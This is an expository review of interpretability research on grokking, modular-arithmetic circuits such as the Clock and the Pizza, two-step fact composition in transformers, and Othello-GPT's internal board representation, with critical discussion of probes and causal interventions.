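A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both answer every training pair correctly, so training accuracy doesn't explain why one replaces the other. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the generalising circuit is more *efficient*, meaning that it needs smaller weights to give the correct answers equally high scores. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still reduce the loss by raising the scores of those answers, which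 makes it more confident. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay discourages. Training can therefore lower the combined penalty from the loss and weight decay by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

On this account, grokking requires the generalising circuit to be both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two look-up tables, one correct on every input and the other correct only on the training examples. Training could adjust the strength of each table. The simulation grokked when the first table was more efficient but slower to learn. It never generalised when the first table was less efficient, and it generalised without delay when both tables were learned at the same speed.

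The generalising circuit's advantage should depend on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit must store something extra for each new pair, whereas the circles already give the right answer for it. With very few pairs, memorising should be more efficient, and at some critical number of pairs the two circuits should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113.

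They first tested efficiency directly by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given score. In networks that had generalised, the number of examples did not affect the size of the weights needed.

The next two predictions concern what they call *ungrokking*. They trained a network on all the pairs until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small subset. Nothing in the subset contradicted the general method, yet below a certain subset size the network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero. The fall was sharp, as predicted. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, which was the third, less obvious prediction. Changing that strength alters how heavily training penalises both circuits but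 not which of them is more efficient.

The fourth prediction was *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are evenly matched. Varma and colleagues did 200 training runs using 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly showed it. In one, accuracy settled at 83%. This supports the theory less strongly than the other results do, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but didn't require it. The researchers also suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

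In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that grokking is a fall in the complexity of the whole network, which they measured by how far they could compress its weights. A look-up table compresses badly. Listing 3,830 arbitrary answers, each one of 113 possibilities, takes about 26,000 bits, and every extra pair adds almost seven more, whereas a rule takes the same space however many pairs it covers.

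A network's weights also contain a lot of random detail left over from training, which would hide any such difference. DeMoss and colleagues therefore rounded and simplified the weights as much as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. They did this for networks trained on each of the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without weight decay or any similar penalty, the compressed size stayed large and the networks never generalised.

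The networks in their main result were trained with an additional penalty that pushes weights towards simple, compressible patterns, which may partly explain the fall in size. A cruder measure that only rounds the weights did not show the rise and fall in networks trained on addition or subtraction with ordinary weight decay. The result is consistent with the efficiency account but doesn't establish that falling complexity causes generalisation.

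### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that it relies on weight decay, because Power and colleagues' networks grokked without it. They suspect that other, hidden features of training also favour the generalising circuit. One candidate is numerical instability. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described sudden disruptions late in training, which they called slingshots, and argued that these could cause grokking without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues produced slingshots in a one-layer network by calculating the loss less precisely, so that many of the small corrections to the weights rounded to zero. But many of their networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots are not necessary when weight decay is present.

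In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, with two other penalties. One penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which favours having many weights at zero. The other favours tables of weights with a simple overall pattern. Networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked with all three penalties, and the delay was longer when the penalty was weaker. When the penalty was on absolute sizes, the sum of squares increased even as the network generalised, so grokking does not always involve a fall in that sum.

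This result seems to conflict with an earlier one by Nanda and colleagues, who also penalised absolute sizes, at three strengths, and never saw grokking. The two teams used different kinds of network, and Notsawo and colleagues' theory applies only to small penalties, because a large one can prevent the network from fitting even its training data. Either fact might explain the conflict. The efficiency account probably still holds in a more general form, in which the network adopts the general method because it incurs a smaller penalty, whatever measure the training penalises.

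Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, address why memorising comes first by treating grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed memorising by having networks learn random answers, and timed generalising on modular division. Both generally took less time in larger networks, but memorising sped up more. The smallest networks did neither. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the training answers, because generalising was faster. Memorising was faster only in networks above a second size threshold, and those networks grokked.

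From the trends in these times, Song and Ye predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no size of network would grok consistently. At moduli 197 and 199, at least one of the ten runs at every size they tried showed no delay. Nanda and colleagues' networks had similarly generalised immediately at modulus 401 when trained on 30% of the pairs. Song and Ye acknowledge that some memorising may happen during the period they count as generalising, so the two times they measure are not fully separate. Their account concerns when a delay appears, and it is compatible with the view that networks end up using the general method because it is more efficient.

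### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues' networks all learned versions of one method, but slightly different networks can learn another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and called the angle-adding method the Clock. It requires multiplying values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which the attention step makes possible. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it weighted all inputs equally, the networks still placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but they used a different method, which the researchers called the Pizza.

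The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The point halfway between 8 and 10 lies towards 9, directly opposite 3. All three pairs add to 6 on a 12-hour clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible answer has such a line, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

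To treat the two ends of a line alike, the network needs an absolute value, which drops the minus sign from a number. Ordinary neurons can do this easily. Compared with the Clock's, the resulting scores contain an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 6 and of 1 and 7 are both the exact centre, although the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8, so the Pizza cannot distinguish such pairs. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have very weak scores.

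Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the method. When they left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because input pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. A Clock network with three circles was 100% accurate. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula.

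Zhong and colleagues then varied how strongly attention could depend on the input. As this dependence increased, the method switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a higher level in wider networks. Many networks used neither method, so, as with the tic-tac-toe programs, perfect answers alone are not enough to identify the method. Of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% had numbers arranged in circles by the researchers' strict standard, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail. These shares come from experiments that deliberately weakened attention to varying degrees, so they don't indicate how common each method is in ordinary transformers.

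*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues instead that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. It acknowledges that earlier studies found large differences, for instance that simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. The disagreement may be partly about the level of description. The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles and give scores that contain cos(w(a + b − c)), so they count as one algorithm if described only by those features. They still differ in which sums a damaged network gets wrong, which is a reason to count them as two.

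The method a network appears to use can depend on how researchers describe its activations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that grok multiplication modulo a prime number also add angles, but that this is hard to see when the numbers are in the wrong order. In that order, the activations seemed to involve every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. The paper reorders the numbers using powers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before they repeat, starting with the zeroth power. Each number can be labelled with its power, called its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers then means adding their labels. The number 2 has label 2 and the number 6 has label 3, so their product has label 5. The fifth power of 3 is 5 modulo 7, which matches 2 × 6 = 12, since 12 − 7 = 5. With the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies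 stand out in the activations.

The circular structure also appears when the numbers are shown as pictures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that grokked modular addition and combined wave-like features using the same trigonometric rules.

### How a person would do it

Most people would add 55 and 71 to get 126, notice that this is more than 113, and subtract 113. The network has nothing that stands for 126. It goes straight from two points on each circle to a third, and because a circle has no largest number, it never needs to subtract. It also scores all 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score, whereas a person works out only one.

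Zhong and colleagues point out that people use something like the Clock when they reason that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. But a person uses one dial, with the numbers in their usual order, and counts or moves along it. Very few people would think of adding a second dial in case the first was hard to read. The network uses several dials at once, often with neighbouring numbers far apart, and multiplies coordinates.

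The person's method is also much easier to adapt. To find 55 + 71 modulo 100, a person subtracts 100 instead of 113 and gets 26. The network would presumably still answer 13, since its input has no place for the modulus and its frequencies are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn. Nanda and colleagues trained new networks to study moduli of 53, 109 and 401. Unlike large language models, the network also can't do ordinary addition, because it has no symbol for any number above 112. Its method is general in that it gives the right answer for the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training, but those pairs come from the same table as the training pairs.

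## Two-step questions about facts: what a grokked network can and cannot combine

Questions about facts allow a harder test of generalisation than modular addition does, because researchers can teach a network a fact on its own and later ask it to combine that fact with another for the first time. For example, a network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" must complete "Barack's wife was born in" with the year, without first writing "Michelle".

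The answer takes two steps, from Barack to Michelle and from Michelle to 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question. Language models often give both facts correctly when asked for each one alone, but still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap.

The way a standard transformer stores facts helps explain this. Each layer has its own weights, and activations pass through the layers once, from first to last, so the network can only look up a fact in a layer the activations haven't reached yet. If it arrives at "Michelle" in layer 5 of 8, only the last three layers remain for the second step. The network then can't use a copy of "Michelle was born in 1964" stored in layer 3, although that copy would be enough to answer a direct question about Michelle.

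### Two copies of the same fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested this in an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities chosen at random, which gave 40,000 single facts. The researchers set aside 5% of these as "isolated" facts, which appeared in training singly but never as part of a two-step question. The other 38,000 "familiar" facts could also appear in two-step training questions.

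This gave two tests. One used new combinations of familiar facts. The other was out-of-distribution, and combined two isolated facts.

In one run, the network trained on 7.2 two-step questions for every familiar fact. It passed 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 training steps. By then, its accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts had not exceeded 9.2%, and it took around 50 times as many steps to approach 100%. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

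More two-step questions per fact shortened the delay. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the world while keeping the same number of questions per fact made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the delay depends on the mix of data rather than the amount.

Their explanation is the efficiency account from modular addition. At 7.2 questions per fact, a network that memorises everything must store 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step answers, or about 314,000 items in total. A general method needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. Extra questions increase the first total much faster than the second, whereas a larger world increases both in proportion.

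To find the method, the researchers used the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final output and shows which token it would produce. They also intervened on the network with causal tracing. In the example, this would mean running the network on the question about Barack's wife, replacing one activation with its value from a question about Barack's mother, and checking whether the answer changed.

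The generalising circuit has two halves. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and hold "Michelle" at layer 5, along with the relation "born in", which has not been used yet. The upper layers use both to look up her birth year, 1964.

The logit lens could read the bridge at layer 5 from the start of grokking, when the network was still getting most new questions wrong. But replacing the layer 5 activation had little effect on the answer at first, and the effect grew as accuracy rose. The network was probably answering the training questions from memory and making little use of the first step, even though it computed that step correctly. Anyone who had only read the activations would have concluded too early that the network used a two-step method.

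The circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. Training stores a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact serves as the second step of some training question, and isolated facts never do. When asked to combine two of them, the network still found the right bridge in layer 5, but the upper layers stored no facts about it.

### Why comparison carried over

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for instance to say whether one person is younger than, older than or the same age as another. The data covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the facts were isolated. The networks again generalised only after a long delay, but this time they succeeded on the isolated facts too.

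Comparing ages also takes two facts, but neither depends on the other. The network looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, and could look up an isolated fact in the same way as a familiar one.

In a harder version, the researchers withheld some people's ages from the network. They gave it only a small random share of the comparisons between those people and people whose ages it had been given, then asked it to compare two people whose ages were withheld. A person could solve this by working out that someone older than an 11-year-old and younger than a 13-year-old must be 12. The network answered 99.3% correctly, where guessing would get a third right. When the researchers asked it for the missing ages, it gave most of them correctly, although training had never required it to produce them.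 This is good evidence that the network learned some structure and didn't only store answers, though the world it was trained on was very orderly.

### Using the same layers twice

If composition fails because the second fact is stored in layers the computation has already passed, one remedy is to run those layers again. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers of a network share their weights with the last four, so every fact was available in both halves. The network then learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than it learned to combine familiar ones.

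He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, examined what such a network gains from grokking. They used a transformer with shared weights and a world of the same size, with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. They kept 5% of the facts out of all two-step training questions. They gave the network 18 two-step questions per familiar fact.

Accuracy on the training data levelled off at about 100,000 steps. Over roughly the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to detect the correct bridge in the middle layers for questions about isolated facts. The network then learned to use the bridge to reach the answer, and its accuracy stabilized after about 1 million steps.

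He and colleagues trained a second network with extra questions that paired each isolated fact with a familiar one. During training, this network saw each isolated fact in the same step where the test would need it, but it never saw the test questions, which combined two isolated facts. By 300,000 training steps, it was reaching its correct answers through the bridge, as the first network did much later. A third network received extra questions with isolated facts only in the second step. Its accuracy also rose late, in a curve that looked like grokking, but the logit lens did not detect the correct bridge in its middle layers.

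The researchers then trained all three networks on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and the two-step questions answerable from those old facts. This training data included no two-step questions about the new facts.

| Extra questions in original training | Accuracy on isolated facts | Correct bridge in middle layers | After learning new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rises late, stable after about 1 million steps | Yes | Often succeeds with a new fact in the first step, fails with one in the second |
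| Isolated facts in both steps | Rises early | Yes | Same as above |
| Isolated facts in the second step only | Rises late | No | Recalls new facts but does not combine them with old ones |

He et al. conclude that grokking does not give a network a new way of reasoning. They argue that the path forms early for familiar facts, and that the long delay is the time the network takes to connect isolated facts to it. With enough two-step examples, a network can learn the same path without the delay. The third network shows that a late rise in accuracy does not establish that the expected circuit has formed, which matters for any criterion of reasoning that requires an intermediate step.

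The claim that the networks follow the same path is less secure. It relies on the logit lens, and Wang and colleagues had found that a bridge can be readable well before it has much influence on the answer. The early path may also be partly due to the use of 18 questions per fact, since Wang and colleagues' network hardly grokked on familiar facts at that number. The separate test with new facts is stronger evidence, because the first two networks behaved alike and the third did not.

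The most revealing result is the failure with new facts in the second step. The first two networks learned the new facts and could recover the correct bridge, but could not then use it to reach a new fact. To do so, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. He and colleagues therefore conclude that a network with this circuit has not fully mastered composition. Their paper is a preprint about synthetic facts and networks with shared weights. They acknowledge that they could not search widely for other kinds of training that produce the misleading curve.

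### Where a fact is stored and what form it takes

Shared weights should make every fact available to both steps, so storage in the wrong layer does not easily explain this failure. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, suggest another cause. A network learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns that Hay was born in a town called Showing. The internal state that makes the network output a name may not work for looking up facts about that name. Writing out the middle step avoids the problem because "Hay" then becomes an ordinary input.

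Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built networks that do this conversion internally. The networks run the same four layers twice. Between runs, they convert the predicted bridge into its input embedding, which the second run reads. The researchers tested the networks on questions whose bridge had never been a bridge in training.

Two of the three versions answered almost all of these questions. A standard transformer and a plain looped one, which also ran its layers twice, never got more than 1.2% right. An earlier design from *DiscoLoop* (2026), which adds the embedding back into the network differently, did no better on this test, although it had generalised in that paper's experiments.

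The training set had only twice as many two-step questions as single facts in the part of the world those questions came from, a much lower ratio than He and colleagues used. Zhang and Chen accept that a plain looped network can succeed when trained on many more two-step questions. The form of the bridge therefore seems to matter most when examples are scarce.

Studies in this line usually train a network to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen's networks did less well when trained to predict every token. The most successful version reached an average peak accuracy of 78% on the unfamiliar questions. Accuracy then fell in most runs and ended between 14% and 86%, compared with at least 96% under answer-only training. During the decline, the network could still recall both facts but could no longer complete the second step.

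He and colleagues say that standard transformers appear unable to combine isolated facts, even with extensive training. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained one to do so by changing only the training data. The second relation in a two-step question comes later in the input than it does when a fact appears alone, so they showed the network each individual fact a second time, with a filler token that moved its relation to the later position. In a small world of 200 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose after a delay and eventually became perfect.

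The network still needed two-step questions about familiar facts in its training, and without them it failed even on questions about those facts. It also failed on isolated facts when only those facts appeared in the shifted format. The familiar facts seem to have connected the format to a method the network already had. Standard transformers can therefore overcome this limitation, but the remedy requires researchers to prepare every fact for the second step in advance.

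### Real facts and large language models

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce grokking with facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia. The original data contain about one two-step question for every two single facts, far too few for grokking, judging by the artificial worlds. The researchers used a language model to generate more facts and questions, some of them false, until there were 8 comparison questions and 6.25 composition questions per fact. They then trained a small GPT-2-style network for up to about 300,000 steps.

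Comparison questions asked, for example, whether two places were in the same country. The extra data raised accuracy on unfamiliar comparison questions from 59% to 96%. On composition questions, the network reached 93% with familiar facts but only 7% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 3% without the extra data. The paper's abstract reports accuracies of up to 95 to 100%, which do not hold for unfamiliar composition questions. The study, which included real facts, found the same division between comparison and composition as Wang and colleagues did. When the researchers used full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements, even comparison improved only modestly.

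Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts to four models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). The facts formed 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace, and each fact was phrased in 30 ways. For 450 chains, the training data also included two-step questions with answers. The test asked two-step questions about the other 243. All the models did well when they could write out the middle step, but when they had to answer without it, their accuracy was no better than chance.

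They also tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. If that were the only obstacle, about half the pairs should have ended up in the right order by chance. They forced Llama to store the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still failed. Training the model to represent the bridge in a middle layer did not help either.

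The models did better when the two facts appeared together in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, the researchers taught Llama that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model averaged about 20% accuracy without writing the middle step, well above chance. Nobody could have published the answers, because the people were invented, so the model must have combined the two facts itself.

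Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this success after the failure with two invented facts. But it fits He and colleagues' result, because the new fact always came first and the second step used a fact from the model's original training. Ye and colleagues, whose work Venuto and Venuto summarise, found the same asymmetry in small transformers trained from scratch. When a fact had never been combined with another in training, those networks could use it in the first step but not in the second. Balesni and colleagues did not test the obvious comparison, a real fact in the first step followed by an invented one in the second.

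Other evidence suggests that storage order does matter for facts that a model learned from ordinary text. According to Venuto and Venuto, Biran and colleagues inserted activations from later layers of pretrained models into earlier ones, which gave the models another chance to look up the second fact. The models then correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had previously got wrong. Lindsey and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, found both circuits that went through the bridge and circuits that took a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models take the steps in the layer order that a circuit like Wang and colleagues' would imply.

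High scores on questions about real facts are harder to interpret, because the answer may appear directly in a model's training text. If that text includes "Barack Obama's wife was born in 1964", the model can give the year without combining two facts. Balesni and colleagues also tested frontier models on two-step questions about real people and things. The models did better with written steps than without, though the gap may narrow as models grow. The comparison predates the models of 2026, so it may understate what current systems can do without written steps.

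None of this establishes that large language models acquire two-step methods by grokking. Li and colleagues came closest to observing grokking during pretraining, and found delays that differed between groups of texts, but they did not test two-step questions of this kind. The model they studied sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the loss on a text had levelled off, the model's choice of experts for that text kept changing, and different texts came to use more similar sequences of experts. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards computation that texts share. The change could accompany the formation of general circuits, but similar sequences of experts do not show what the model is computing.

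### A person's memory and the network's

The steps these networks take are closer to a person's than those of any other network discussed so far. Someone asked what year Barack's wife was born presumably thinks of Michelle and then of her year of birth. The modular addition network, by contrast, multiplied coordinates on several circles at once.

People and these networks use memory differently. Someone who has long known where Hay was born, and learns today that Russ has married her, can say where Russ's wife was born. It makes little difference if the marriage is the old fact and the birthplace is the new one, because the person can think of Hay and then search the same memory again. He and colleagues contrast their networks with this human adaptability, but they did not test people. People sometimes fail to connect two things they know, so a proper comparison would measure how often they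 fail when given the same facts and no chance to write anything down.

Keeping separate copies of a fact could also make the fact harder to correct. A person who learned that Michelle was really born in 1963 would correct one memory and use it to answer questions about either Michelle or Barack's wife. In a network like Wang and colleagues', training on the corrected fact alone might change the copy in the lower layers but not the one in the upper layers. The network would then answer 1963 when asked when Michelle was born, but 1964 when asked when Barack's wife was born.

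## Othello: a board that the network was never shown

A network has to work out one thing the question leaves out, such as Michelle, to answer a two-step question, but it may have to work out the contents of 64 squares to predict legal moves in the board game Othello.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

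A record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, for example E3, D3, C5. Discs never leave the board, so it is easy to tell from the list which squares are occupied, but harder to tell what colour each disc is. In this example, the disc on D4, which is not in the list, starts out black. White's disc at D3 traps it against a white disc at D5 and turns it white, then Black's disc at C5 traps it against the black disc at E3 and turns it black again.

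The disc colours determine which moves are legal. White can reply at D3 if Black opens with E3, but not if Black opens with C5, because C5 turns D5 black and leaves White without a disc at the far end of the line from D3.

### Training on moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games. A computer had generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. Each of the 60 playable squares appeared as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input described the rules, the board or which squares were neighbours. Since the moves were random, the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

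In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another network, trained on about 112,000 games between expert players, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

To check whether the network had memorised sequences of moves, the researchers retrained it without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. The researchers acknowledge that some positions that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only the moves, so it could not have memorised the missing sequences.

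### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% error for probes trained on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

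Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her, because the activations might hold only a compressed copy of the move list, which a non-linear probe could learn to turn into a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern. The test on an untrained network partly answers it, because the probes did badly with that network's activations even though they also carry some information about the moves. But training might have made the network store the move list more neatly without making it compute the board.

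The researchers' interventions provided stronger evidence. They adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. For example, if they changed D4 from black to white just after Black had opened with E3, the network should stop predicting D3 as White's reply. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers, because later layers drew on information from before the change and partly restored the original board.

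With the intervention, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 without it. Both missing a legal move and predicting an illegal one counted as errors. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those positions could not have appeared in training, so the network was not simply recalling moves that had followed them.

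Li and colleagues also used interventions to find which squares influenced a prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because a move's quality depends on more of the board than its legality does.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Neel Nanda, who also led the modular addition study, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. He first reported this in a personal project, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

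| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Suppose a number in the activations is high when D4 belongs to the player about to move and low when it belongs to the opponent. A high value means D4 is black on Black's turn and white on White's turn. A linear probe for black gives the number the same weight on every turn, so if it is right on one turn, it will be wrong on the next. A non-linear probe can combine the number with whose turn it is.

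This problem does not affect empty squares. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed black or white at random for the rest would be right about 76% of the time. That is close to the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". For this reason, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, consider these labels the more natural choice, and they found that the labels worked even in a network with one layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found attention heads that attended only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

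Li and colleagues had looked for the board as a spectator would describe it. Their linear probes failed, but this ruled out only the categories they had tried. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The categories that worked here were familiar ones that any player might use. A network might also use categories that people have no name for, and researchers could then easily conclude that it had no structure.

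A later re-analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), examines how much of the board a probe could predict without calculating flips. Its most informative baseline predicts the board from the colour each disc had when it was placed and how long ago that was. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network tracks flips. By this standard, the claim that the network has a world model is strongest for "mine" and "yours".

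The re-analysis also found that the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions, and in 98.67% of those after a missed turn. Move lists don't mark missed turns, so a network that only alternated between players would often be wrong about whose turn it was. Othello-GPT must have some way to detect most missed turns, perhaps from the board itself.

### Linearity, layout and causal effect

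The linear probes changed Mitchell's mind. A linear probe is too simple to replay the game from a list of moves, so the network must have done most of the replaying. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. The result is stronger evidence that the network tracks colours than that it tracks empty squares, since a linear probe could identify empty squares from the move list alone. So by the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues later gave, the colours are the part that the network has clearly learned.

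However, whether a representation is linear depends on what the researcher is looking for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A researcher looking for the distance would call this non-linear, although Newton's law uses the square of the distance. As with any probe, the result also doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

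Another argument is that the representation resembles the layout of the board. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of the 64 probes as points and joined the points for neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the points formed a distorted but recognisable grid. But they also formed a jumbled version of the grid for an untrained network, which cannot have learned that B4 is next to C4. The researchers suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. If so, the probes could have picked up some of the layout from the boards used to train them, and only the clearer shape in the trained networks counts as evidence.

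Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for the board's layout by comparing the embeddings of different squares in models trained on Othello, which avoids the problem with the probes. In the examples they show, the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it on the board. But neighbouring squares often become playable at similar times, so a network could learn to represent them similarly from move statistics alone, much as word counts can produce a rough map of Middle-earth.

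The causal evidence is the most convincing. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal board by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. This took one addition per layer, whereas Li and colleagues had used a series of small adjustments calculated from their non-linear probe. The network's predictions for the changed board averaged 0.10 errors after a disc was flipped and 0.02 after one was erased, compared with about 2.7 when the activations were left alone. Beckmann and Queloz cite a proposal that an internal feature counts as a representation only if it affects the relevant behaviour and the network uses it in a way that explains its success. The board seems to meet both conditions, because changing it led the network to predict the right moves for the new position rather than just disrupting its output.

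These interventions show that the board can control the predictions, but they don't rule out other influences in ordinary play. The result also may not apply to other games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the boards that probes decoded from chess models and the moves the models predicted. Training the models to make the board easier to decode hardly improved the legality of their moves.

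### Local rules and shortcuts

A player needs to know the rules as well as the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates the board after each move and a condition that determines which moves are legal. A person can learn both as one short rule that applies everywhere on the board. Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local rules instead.

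Part of the reason is that Othello-GPT has only eight layers and cannot pass a finished board back to an earlier layer. A person replaying a game updates the board after each move, up to 60 times, but the network must compute the position from the whole list of moves in a few steps. Nanda and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that the network also represents which discs have just flipped. That information is useful for updating the board one move at a time, which the network has too few layers to do for a whole game.

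Mitchell describes how a group of student researchers, Lin and colleagues, identified some of the local rules in 2024. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct if the new disc has trapped the discs at B4 and C4 against one at D4, but the neuron responds regardless of their colours. When it is wrong, other parts of the network usually correct the result. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played. These timing neurons may be useful because corners and edges are rarely playable early in the game.

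Lin and colleagues thought the network most likely computes the board with many such heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact method. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which made mostly accurate predictions using circles moving on other circles. She contrasts this with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that is much easier to understand and use.

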